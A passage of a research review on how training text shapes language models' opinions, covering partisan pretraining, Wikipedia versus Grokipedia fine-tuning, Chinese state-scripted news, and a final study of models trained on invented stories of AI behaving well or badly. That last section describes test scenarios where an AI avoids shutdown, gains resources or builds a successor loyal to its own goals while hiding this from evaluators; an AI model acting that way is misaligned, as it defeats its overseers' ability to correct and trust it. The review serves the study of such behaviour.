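| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

An even spread over the answers has a distance of 0.178, so prompting Llama-2-7B gave almost no improvement over it. Two samples of people from the same group differ by 0.031, which is a practical lower limit for a model's distance. The paper reports an improvement of 32 to 46 percent, although the averages in its table give 32 to 40 percent. Gains were similar on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

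The improvement went beyond a general shift towards typical American answers. When the researchers named different levels of education in the prompt, the fine-tuned model's predictions differed more between distant levels than between neighbouring ones, as people's answers do. The original model showed no such pattern. SubPOP included only two of the six education levels, so the model had generalised to the other four.

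### Resemblance is weak evidence about causes

SubPOP shows that a model can come to resemble a group without training on the group's own writing. The dataset contained poll percentages for other groups, but no separate answers for any age group. Yet after training on it, Llama-2-7B's distance from the answers of people aged 65 and over fell from 0.195 to 0.115. A model's resemblance to older people is therefore not enough to show that its developers added text by older people.

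It is even harder to tell why a commercial model resembles a particular group. OpenAI's published description of its early raters shows a mostly young, college-educated workforce with almost nobody aged 65 or over, which fits the groups its models resembled. But Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the scores reflect the raters' opinions, because the workers and data behind OpenAI's commercial systems are not public. The groups also overlap, so a model that learned its stances from liberal journalists would probably resemble graduates and high earners too, even if their writing had no separate influence. Much of what a corpus contains about a group's opinions also comes from people outside the group.

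A model's answers can match every demographic group poorly even if the corpus strongly influenced them. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) reports that models give strongly biased answers with little variation on each topic, and that the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. This counts against the idea that one group's opinions dominate a model's answers, but the corpus could still account for them. For example, a model could combine one community's writing on guns with another's on religion and produce a set of answers that no group holds.

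## Further training on left-leaning and right-leaning text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues took two models from 2019, Facebook's RoBERTa and OpenAI's GPT-2, trained them further on partisan text and tested them again. Both models are tiny by current standards, at roughly 125 million parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But the experiment clearly shows how the method works and where it can mislead.

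The team assembled six corpora, one each of left-leaning, center and right-leaning text from news outlets and from the discussion site Reddit. They used political ratings of media outlets from the company AllSides to categorize the news, and existing lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums to categorize the Reddit posts. Each Reddit corpus has between about 800,000 and 950,000 posts, or 33 to 47 million tokens. They removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, to avoid creating hateful models, and then continued pretraining a fresh copy of each model on each corpus.

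The center corpora could serve as controls, but the center Reddit corpus is a poor match because it comes from forums that are not about politics. Its effect could differ from that of left-leaning Reddit because of subject matter as well as slant. Comparing left-leaning with right-leaning Reddit is safer, since both consist largely of political argument.

### Turning answers into a compass score

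Feng and colleagues measured the models' politics with the political compass test, in which respondents rate 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score from -10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from -10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). The website that publishes the test, The Political Compass, scores social attitudes separately because it regards left and right as "essentially a measure of economics". Critics object to the test's vague statements and unclear scoring, but many studies of language models use it.

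RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text, so the researchers showed it each statement followed by "I ... with this statement" and had it fill the gap. Among its ten most probable words, they added up the probabilities of the positive words (such as "agree" and "endorse") and, separately, those of the negative words (such as "disagree" and "oppose"). They took the larger total as the model's answer and counted the answer as strong if the totals differed by more than 0.3.

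If the positive words have a total probability of 0.64 and the negative words 0.36, the lead is 0.28 and the model "agrees". If further training raises the positive total to 0.66, the lead becomes 0.32 and the model "strongly agrees". But a larger rise, from 0.52 to 0.64, leaves the answer at "agrees". A compass score can therefore exaggerate small changes in a model's probabilities and hide larger ones.

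The researchers had GPT-2 respond to each statement ten times and used another model as a classifier to label each response as agreeing or disagreeing. They discarded responses that the classifier labeled with less than 90 percent confidence and averaged the rest. Three people checked 110 responses from language models and found a clear stance in 80. The classifier labeled 97 percent of those 80 correctly.

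### One large shift and many small ones

Left-leaning corpora generally moved the models towards the left and liberal ends of the two axes, and right-leaning corpora moved them towards the right and conservative ends. In the most striking case, training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to -3.03 on a 20-point scale.

Most shifts were far smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, and the news corpora changed it by 0.64. News had a larger effect on the economic score, changing it by an average of 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that people on Reddit argue more about "culture war" subjects, while news organizations report more on the economy.

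The Reddit average of 1.60 is hard to reconcile with the largest shift. If one of the three Reddit corpora moved the social score by 6 points, the average size of the shifts must be at least 2, even if the other two corpora had no effect. The researchers may have let shifts in opposite directions cancel out, in which case 1.60 understates how far the model typically moved.

Further training on news moved RoBERTa's economic score by 0.90 on average, about the size of a typical unmodified model's economic leaning. Feng and colleagues tested 14 such models, including GPT-4, and their economic scores were on average 0.87 from the center.

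Some of this movement may not be due to the text's politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned newer models on pairs of datasets, one neutral and one full of political content. Fine-tuning changed the compass scores, but the political datasets generally did not shift them differently from the neutral ones. There were exceptions. In one comparison, neutral data barely moved the social score of Google's Gemma, while political data moved it well beyond what chance would explain. A shift after training on partisan text is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the text's politics caused it. Feng and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence because left-leaning and right-leaning corpora tended to move the models in opposite directions, which further training alone cannot explain.

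### Later text and more text

Feng and colleagues also divided each corpus at January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump first became president, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. In most cases, the model trained on the later text ended up further from the center, which the researchers attribute to growing polarization in American news and social media. In one exception, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on earlier ones. The researchers speculate that it picked up Trump supporters' hostility to the economic establishment.

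The later Reddit corpora were also larger. The left-leaning Reddit data included about 238,000 dated posts from before the inauguration and 558,000 from after it. The amount of text, rather than its tone, could therefore explain some of the difference between the earlier and later models, although another of the team's experiments suggests that the amount has a limited effect.

The researchers tried to create an extreme model by training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more epochs (complete passes through the corpus). Its economic scores stayed close to the center. Its social scores moved somewhat but remained far from 10 or -10. The researchers took this as reassurance that simply adding text would not produce an extreme model, but warned that someone might succeed by other means.

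The result may reflect the scale as much as the model. To score 10 on the social axis, a respondent has to give the most conservative answer to almost every statement that counts towards it. Few people in a right-leaning forum would do that, so even a model that imitated the forum perfectly would score well below 10.

### Effects on detecting hate speech and misinformation

Feng and colleagues tested whether partisan training affects other tasks by training RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. All five models learned each task from the same labelled examples, so any systematic difference between them had to come from the earlier partisan training.

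Overall accuracy changed little. On misinformation, the original RoBERTa scored 88.8 percent, the version trained on left-leaning news 88.6 percent, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit 86.0 percent. The differences were clearer for particular targets of hate speech. The table shows percentage scores for the four partisan versions.

| Target of hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
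|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The left-trained models were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also conclude that right-trained models were better at detecting hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people, but the evidence for that is weaker. The model trained on right-leaning news did best on hate speech against men, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit did worst.

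When classifying misinformation, left-trained models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN, while right-trained models did the opposite. For example, Bernie Sanders claimed that people in Flint paid three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water in Vermont. The dataset's fact-checkers had rated the claim false, but both left-trained models classified it as true. Both right-trained models made the same error with a false claim by Trump that crime was reaching record levels.

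Unlike the compass test, these tasks have labelled correct answers, so they can show that partisan training led models to accept false claims from their own side.

Partisan training can have wider effects in larger models. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on left-coded or right-coded material about economics, and its answers on most other topics moved in the same political direction. Models trained on the right-coded material also preferred right to left when asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. At least part of the change may therefore be a loose association with the word "right" rather than new political views.

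### Training on Wikipedia or Grokipedia

Feng and colleagues' left-leaning and right-leaning sources differ in subject matter as well as slant, since each side chooses what to write about. For a closer comparison, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same models trained on Wikipedia with versions trained on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with entries on the same subjects. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025, with entries written by its language model Grok, and presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia.

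They selected 52,304 Wikipedia articles about politics and politicians that also had Grokipedia entries. They then trained separate copies of two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on each encyclopedia's versions of the articles. Each copy made a single pass through about 165 million tokens for the smaller model or 172 million for the larger. The researchers call this fine-tuning, but it was effectively continued pretraining because the text consisted of articles rather than example conversations. They used QLoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small number of additional ones.

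Elbouanani and colleagues measured how the models responded to people with different politics, rather than scoring the models' own politics. A model first gave its view on one of the 62 compass statements. Another model, playing a user, then spent five turns trying to persuade it. After each turn, several model judges labelled the response as challenging the user's position, accepting it with reservations, accepting it fully, or accepting it and taking it further. Either of the last two labels counts as adoption.

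The design separates users' politics from the positions they defend. A left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it extends the power of the state. Elbouanani and colleagues tested four Qwen and Llama models on such arguments before any encyclopedia training. The models were much more likely to adopt progressive positions than conservative ones. They also adopted positions defended by left-wing users 13.6 percentage points more often than those defended by right-wing users, after adjustment for the position itself and other features of the conversation.

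The next table shows this gap in the original Qwen3 models and in the versions trained on each encyclopedia. A positive number means the model adopted left-wing users' arguments more often. Brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Original | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia | Grokipedia minus Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 (13.3 to 19.2) | +13.1 (10.9 to 15.3) | -1.2 (-3.5 to 1.0) | -14.4 (-16.9 to -11.9) |
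| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 (11.8 to 16.7) | +8.6 (6.6 to 10.7) | +0.1 (-0.9 to 1.2) | -8.5 (-10.8 to -6.2) |

After training on Grokipedia, neither model had a gap statistically distinguishable from zero. The smaller model's unadjusted adoption rates favoured right-wing users, especially radical right-wing users, but the adjusted difference of -1.2 points is too small to establish a reversal.

Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, by 3.1 points in the smaller model and 5.7 points in the larger. In the larger model, Wikipedia alone produced about 40 percent of the total reduction. Comparing the Grokipedia versions with the original models would therefore overstate the effect of Grokipedia's content, so the final column of the table is the fairest measure.

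The intervals reflect variation between the 62 statements but not between training runs, because the researchers used a single random seed. The gap in percentage points may also mislead, because it shrinks when a model rarely adopts anyone's arguments. A model that adopts 60 percent of left-wing users' arguments and 45 percent of right-wing users' has a gap of 15 points. If those rates fell to 4 and 3 percent, the gap would be 1 point, although the model would favour left-wing users by the same ratio. Adoption rates close to 0 or 100 percent would explain the larger model's narrow interval after training on Grokipedia. The smaller model's change is harder to explain this way, because the ranking of the users changed too.

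### What else differs between the encyclopedias

Grokipedia's biographies of US politicians are further apart politically than Wikipedia's. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a classifier to estimate whether the author of each sentence in a politician's biography supported conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of Republicans but only 53 percent of Democrats, and it leaned further left for the most liberal politicians. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about politicians the way their supporters would.

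In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models found bias in 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles and 30 percent of the Wikipedia ones. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia's to social liberals. Grok also rated Grokipedia as the less neutral of the two.

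Much of Grokipedia is nevertheless close to a copy of Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared the two at Grokipedia's launch and found that 56 percent of its articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. These articles were very similar to the originals, while those on elected officials and controversial subjects differed more. If some of the 52,304 pairs were nearly identical, the remaining pairs must account for most of the difference between the trained models.

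Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles differ in more than politics. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) found that Grokipedia's articles were longer and harder to read, with fewer references per word. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) reports more moralized language and more emphasis on conflict in Grokipedia, even when the story is the same. A model trained on text like this might become more willing to endorse forceful arguments of any kind.

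Length may be less of a problem. Elbouanani and colleagues give one token total per model size rather than one per encyclopedia, which suggests they used equal amounts of text from both. But Grokipedia's entries are usually longer, so equal amounts would mean shortening or omitting some articles. The date of collection also matters, because Vlahos and colleagues found that the average length of the articles they studied fell from about 15,500 words in Grokipedia's first version to 6,500 in its second.

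AI authorship is the hardest difference to remove. Grokipedia's text is written in a chatbot's style, and a model trained on it may learn some of Grok's ways of responding along with its politics. A useful control would be a third corpus of Wikipedia articles that another model has rewritten to match Grokipedia's length and style without changing their slant. If training on that corpus also removed the gap between left-wing and right-wing users, politics would not be the explanation.

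The encyclopedias also differ in the quality of their sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6 percent of the matching Wikipedia articles. If a model answers differently because one corpus has worse sources, the second premise of the debunking argument is false.

### Being persuaded and holding a position

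Adoption measures how a model treats a user's argument, not the model's own political position. A model that supports higher taxes but gives left-wing and right-wing opponents an equally fair hearing would have a gap of zero. So would a model that has no views and agrees with everyone. The disappearance of the gap after training on Grokipedia therefore does not show that the Qwen models acquired right-wing opinions.

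Koch and Posztos's suggestion about supporters' voices suggests another explanation. A model that learned from Grokipedia to describe each politician sympathetically might also learn to go along with whoever is speaking. Its adoption of users' arguments would rise most for right-wing users, because the original models adopted their arguments less often. The gap between left-wing and right-wing users would then close without any change in the model's own politics. If this explanation is right, adoption should rise for left-wing users too, which can't be determined from the gap alone.

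Feng and colleagues measured the models' political positions, and their experiment helps rule out some other explanations for the encyclopedia result. People wrote the news articles and Reddit posts, so the habits of AI prose cannot account for the shifts in RoBERTa and GPT-2. The encyclopedia experiment used left-leaning and right-leaning articles on the same subjects, so differences in what partisans choose to discuss cannot easily account for its result. The political slant of the text is the one explanation that fits both results. The models in the two experiments ranged from early ones that could barely answer a question to current chat models more than 200 times as large.

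It is unclear whether the same training changes both a model's positions and its treatment of users. The data to test this should already exist, because Elbouanani and colleagues began every conversation by recording the model's own answer to a compass statement, before any user tried to change it. Comparing those first answers between the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions would show whether the models' positions also moved.

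## Further training on Chinese state-scripted news

In China, central bodies such as the Communist Party's Publicity Department write some news articles and direct newspapers to print them. Waight and colleagues tested whether training an open language model on such articles makes its output more favourable to the Chinese government. This experiment is the third of six studies in their 2026 *Nature* paper. In the other five, they looked for the same influence in web corpora and commercial models.

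### Two controls for scripted news

The researchers drew government-scripted and unscripted articles from about a million that 46 Chinese newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. Members of the team had earlier estimated that 5.6 percent of these were scripted. The researchers paired scripted articles with unscripted ones of similar length, from the same year and on similar topics, which left 41,517 of each kind. For a third corpus, they took random Chinese pages of similar length from CulturaX, an open multilingual web corpus, after excluding pages that shared much wording with state text.

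The researchers chose Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model whose training data included very little Chinese text and probably almost no Chinese state media. They continued pretraining a separate copy on each corpus for up to 64,000 examples of 512 tokens, or about 33 million tokens. This is roughly the size of the smallest Reddit corpus in Feng and colleagues' experiment. The researchers saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 examples. They then fine-tuned all these versions and the original Llama 2 on the same 6,706 supervised instruction examples, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions.

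The random web pages control for the effect of more training on Chinese text, which made up very little of Llama 2's original training data. The unscripted articles control for subject matter and the style of Chinese newspapers.

The second control is imperfect in two ways. Its topic categories were as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so the scripted articles might still contain more about national leaders. The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the difference between the two corpora measures the effect of scripting, which is only part of the effect of controlling the press.

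### What a win rate measures

Waight and colleagues asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original Llama 2's and chose the one that reflected more positively on China. The win rate is the percentage of questions on which GPT-4o chose the further-trained version's answer. It would be about 50 percent if the training made no difference.

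After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80 percent. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so chance in the choice of questions cannot explain the result. All three corpora made the answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the strongest effect.

A win rate measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much. Suppose a judge could score each answer's favourability from 0 to 100. If training raised every score by 1 point, the win rate would be 100 percent, although few readers would notice the change. If training raised a tenth of the scores by 80 points and left the rest alone, the judge would have to guess on the unchanged answers, and the win rate would be about 55 percent, even though the average change would be eight times as large. A win rate may also stay level while the answers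 continue to grow more favourable, because an answer that beats the original model's counts as one win whatever the margin.

The researchers also had the judge rate whether each answer, taken alone, reflected positively on China. Scripted news again increased positive answers more than the other two corpora did, which suggests that the high win rate does not come only from slight changes in tone. Some answers changed completely. The table summarises how four versions answered the question "Is China an autocracy?", in translation. The three further-trained versions had completed all 64,000 examples.

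| Further training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. Power is concentrated in the central government. |
| Scripted news | No. China is a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy". |
| Unscripted news | No. China is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system that separates party and government. |
| Random web pages | Yes. China is a unitary state led by the Communist Party. |

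Individual answers do not always follow this order. On whether Chinese local elections are fair, training on random web pages produced a more flattering answer than training on state-controlled newspapers did. The original model answered that the elections are fair "to a certain extent". The version trained on scripted news called them fair and added that the government severely punishes misconduct. The version trained on unscripted news called them fair but listed problems, including that candidates need government approval. The version trained on random web pages called them fair without reservation and described China's electoral system as multi-party, which is misleading because one party controls the state.

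### Other languages and other models

The training mainly affected answers about China. Answers about the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Russia and North Korea changed much less, so the model had not simply become more positive about every government.

Training on scripted news had its largest effect on answers to questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. The effect was smaller in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller still in Korean. English answers about China also became more favourable, but to a lesser extent. Waight and colleagues attribute this pattern to shared tokens. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so training on Chinese text changes how the model processes tokens that also appear in Japanese questions.

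The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusions, including about the spillover between languages. The results also changed little when training adjusted fewer parameters. But the effect of all three corpora shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, even though these were general instructions and not corrections to the model's politics. Post-training in the user's language may therefore undo part of what a model learned from state text, and commercial models receive far more post-training than this one did.

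One of the journal's reviewers objected that the experiment was unlike commercial training because it further trained a fairly small model almost entirely on propaganda. The researchers replied that state text makes up a sizable part of what Chinese web corpora contain on sensitive subjects, and that the model was fine-tuned after its training on scripted news. But they acknowledged that text has more influence when it comes late in training, as the scripted news did for Llama 2. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but the size of the shift may differ in commercial models.

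### How much state text web corpora contain

Waight and colleagues searched the 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX to find out whether commercial models are likely to have trained on such text. They compared each page with their full collection of scripted articles and with almost 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these texts. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 percent showed copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

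About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64 percent. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3.28 to 23.98 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The paper compares the 1.64 percent of pages in the corpus that match state text with the share that come from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, and the first figure is 41 times the second. This comparison overstates the difference because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only the original pages of Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13 percent of pages matched, about a twelfth of the rate for state text.

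Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from a known government or news website. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) later searched another open corpus, FineWeb-2, and found that state media websites supplied just 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, but together they suggest that most state wording enters training data through other sites that repeat it, so removing the official outlets from a corpus would leave most of that wording in place.

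State outlets supply a larger share of web pages in smaller languages. Li and colleagues found that state media from all countries supplied 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones. They also found that, among state media pages in English web crawls, the share from outlets whose governments control the editing rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent public broadcasters blocked the crawlers that collect training data. State media as a whole still made up only 0.19 percent of English pages.

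Companies could have filtered this material out before training, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorized it. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state text, many of them political slogans, and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word. Their completion rates for common phrases from other Chinese web pages were no higher.

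A model might also complete a slogan correctly because the language allows only one sensible ending. To check this, the researchers counted the different endings that followed each opening in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6 percent of the openings from state text had a single ending, compared with 44 percent of those from other pages, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. Memorization shows that the wording was in the models' training data, but it doesn't show that the models adopted the view, because someone who repeats a slogan may be quoting it critically.

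### The same question in Chinese and English

The spillover results suggest that if Chinese state text has influenced commercial models, they should describe China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by putting the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translating the answers so that both were in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, then chose the one that was more positive about its subject. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for questions about other countries.

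In a larger test, the researchers replaced the human raters with model judges. Answers to Chinese prompts about China were more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Within each company, the more capable model had the larger gap. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when answering in Chinese. The results barely changed when the researchers corrected for the judges' disagreements with human raters.

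The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with 822 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions they had posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

These percentages are also win rates, so they do not measure how far apart the answers were. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave an answer more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 percent of the prompts when both models answered in the same language. Changing the developer therefore shifted the answers in one direction even more consistently than changing the language did.

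A difference between languages bears on the first premise of the debunking argument in an unusual way, because a single model gives both answers. The training experiment compares models that learned from different text. A user who reads only one of the languages will probably never see the answer given in the other.

### The pattern across 37 countries

In the sixth study, the researchers looked for the same difference outside China. They chose 37 countries that each have at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers, so that one government could have a large influence on text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

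The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable to the country's government and institutions than the answer in the other language. In the countries with the freest press, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages, or slightly less favourable in the national one. The relationship was much weaker for questions about named leaders, especially with the Claude models, which often avoided judging politicians.

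All the models in the published paper are now obsolete. The researchers repeated the analyses with newer models and reported the results in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a slightly larger set of 38 countries, they again found that answers in the national language favoured those in power more where the press was less free.

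Government text can also make answers more accurate. In a supplementary test, Waight and colleagues asked models in 56 languages when children should receive particular vaccines. The models usually gave the American schedule. Where a country's schedule differed, they were more likely to give the correct local answer if a larger share of the language's speakers lived there. For GPT-4o, the estimated rate of correct local answers rose from 8 percent for a country with 60 percent of the speakers to almost 17 percent for one with 98 percent. Influence from a state source is not always a reason to distrust an answer, and much depends on whether the source was trying to be accurate.

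### Other explanations for the language gap

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best fits all six. The most obvious alternative is that people writing in Chinese are more positive about China than people writing in English, regardless of state involvement.

The training experiment gives this explanation some support. Random web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable to the government, even though the researchers had excluded pages with a lot of state wording. Scripted news had a stronger effect for the same number of examples, but in CulturaX the pages that do not match state text outnumber those that do by about 60 to 1. The non-matching pages could therefore have a larger combined influence on a commercial model, although most of them have nothing to do with politics.

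Ordinary Chinese web pages also reflect state influence. Censorship removes criticism before a crawler can collect it, and a search for copied phrases can't detect what is missing. The researchers regard censorship as part of media control, so they would attribute some of the effect of random web pages to the state as well. The search also misses most indirect influence, so 1.64 percent is probably an underestimate. But the scripted articles are more tightly controlled than most state-influenced text, so an average state-influenced page might shift a model less than the experiment suggests.

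Models might also infer a user's nationality from the language and produce answers that user would like. If so, answers in Danish should favour Denmark, just as answers in Vietnamese favour Vietnam. The models did not favour countries with a free press in this way, which counts against this explanation.

Post-training is harder to rule out. Companies may do more of it in English, and it could make English answers more critical of authoritarian governments. Bladon and Bent traced geopolitical bias to this stage in the models they tested. Waight and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by giving every version the same fine-tuning, but they could not do this in their tests of commercial models. When they repeated the 37-country comparison with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English, the pattern remained, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. This makes it unlikely that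 something peculiar to English explains the result, but post-training could still differ among the national languages.

Countries with little press freedom also differ from the freest ones in wealth and in how much text their people publish online. The six countries in the freest group are all Nordic or Baltic, while the least free group includes India, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. The researchers got similar results with several other measures of media freedom and censorship, but changing the measure does not control for the other differences between the countries. Asking the models about the United States was a better check. Their answers were generally no more favourable in the languages of less free countries, so those languages do not make answers more favourable to governments in general.

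These effects could arise without any government trying to influence language models, and the researchers report no evidence that one had tried. A company could hide the gap by translating every question into English before its model answers, but state text would still be in the training data. To separate the effect of scripted text from that of ordinary Chinese writing, researchers could pretrain one model on a full Chinese corpus and another on the same corpus without the pages that match scripted text. Both corpora would still lack criticism that censors had already removed from the web.

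## Models trained from scratch on altered or historical text

Tice and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with text about AI instead of text from a state. They trained four models on corpora that differed only in what they contained about AI. One corpus had an ordinary amount of text about AI, one had very little, and two had the ordinary amount plus about 1 percent invented documents, in which AI systems behave badly in one corpus and well in the other.

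### Adding and removing text about AI

The researchers created the filtered corpus by removing documents with terms such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "Skynet", the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. They also removed documents that mentioned a robot or other intelligent machine alongside a word such as "kills" or "manipulates". The invented documents describe AI systems facing high-stakes choices and include news articles, research papers and film plots. Those about good behaviour often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it.

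Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 4,174 test questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. Tice and colleagues call one of them misaligned, and it would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or preserve its own goals. In one question, the model being tested must design its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators.

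The invented documents describe situations like those in the 2,671 questions from articles, averaging about 2,800 documents per question in each direction. No documents match the 1,503 questions from textbooks, so those questions test whether the effect extends to new situations.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models had all gone through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

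| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

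Stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it was as clear on the textbook questions as on the article questions. Stories of bad behaviour raised the base model's rate by 6 points on the article questions and barely changed it on the textbook questions.

Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 points on the textbook questions. Ignorance alone cannot explain the fall, because a model that knew nothing about AI would presumably guess, and its rate would move towards 50 percent. Ordinary writing about AI seems to have made misaligned choices more likely. This is uncertain because the filter was deliberately broad and removed many documents about software, biology or the military.

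### One training run per condition

The experiment's margins of error, only 1 or 2 points, cover differences between eight ways of presenting the questions but not between training runs, because Tice and colleagues could afford to train each model only once. Models trained on the same corpus in a different order can give somewhat different answers. The model with the ordinary corpus also started from a partly trained model from an earlier project, while the models with added documents received their data in a new order. The 6-point rise after stories of bad behaviour could therefore be due to chance differences in training rather than to the stories.

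The fall from 45 to 9 percent is much better supported. The team trained five more models on stories of good behaviour, varying when the stories appeared and whether the rest of the corpus was filtered. Several of these models share their early training, so they are not independent repeats. But before post-training, all six models chose the misaligned action on less than 10 percent of the article questions.

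It is less clear how general the lesson was. The models improved far less when the researchers instead added fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The main set of stories also barely changed the models' answers on a standard personality test. Tice and colleagues suggest that the main set may have worked best because it closely matched their test questions.

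The questions also state that the model is an AI and ask what it would do. A base model can answer by predicting how an AI would behave, which the invented documents describe. A model trained on stories of deceptive machines might choose deception without having learned that deception is right. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that pretraining text changes how a model acts in the role of an AI, and weaker evidence about its moral judgments of other people's conduct.

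### When the text appears

After post-training, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour had a 21 percent rate of bad behaviour, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour more clearly may be easier to train out of it.

The result reversed in two further models, for which the researchers added the stories only during the last 9 percent or the last 1 percent of base training. These models received about a tenth as many story tokens, yet they chose the misaligned action on 67 and 74 percent of the article questions. After post-training the rates were 42 and 43 percent, well above the 34 percent for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. This complicates the first premise of the debunking argument, because how a model would have answered depends on the order of its training text as well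 as the content.

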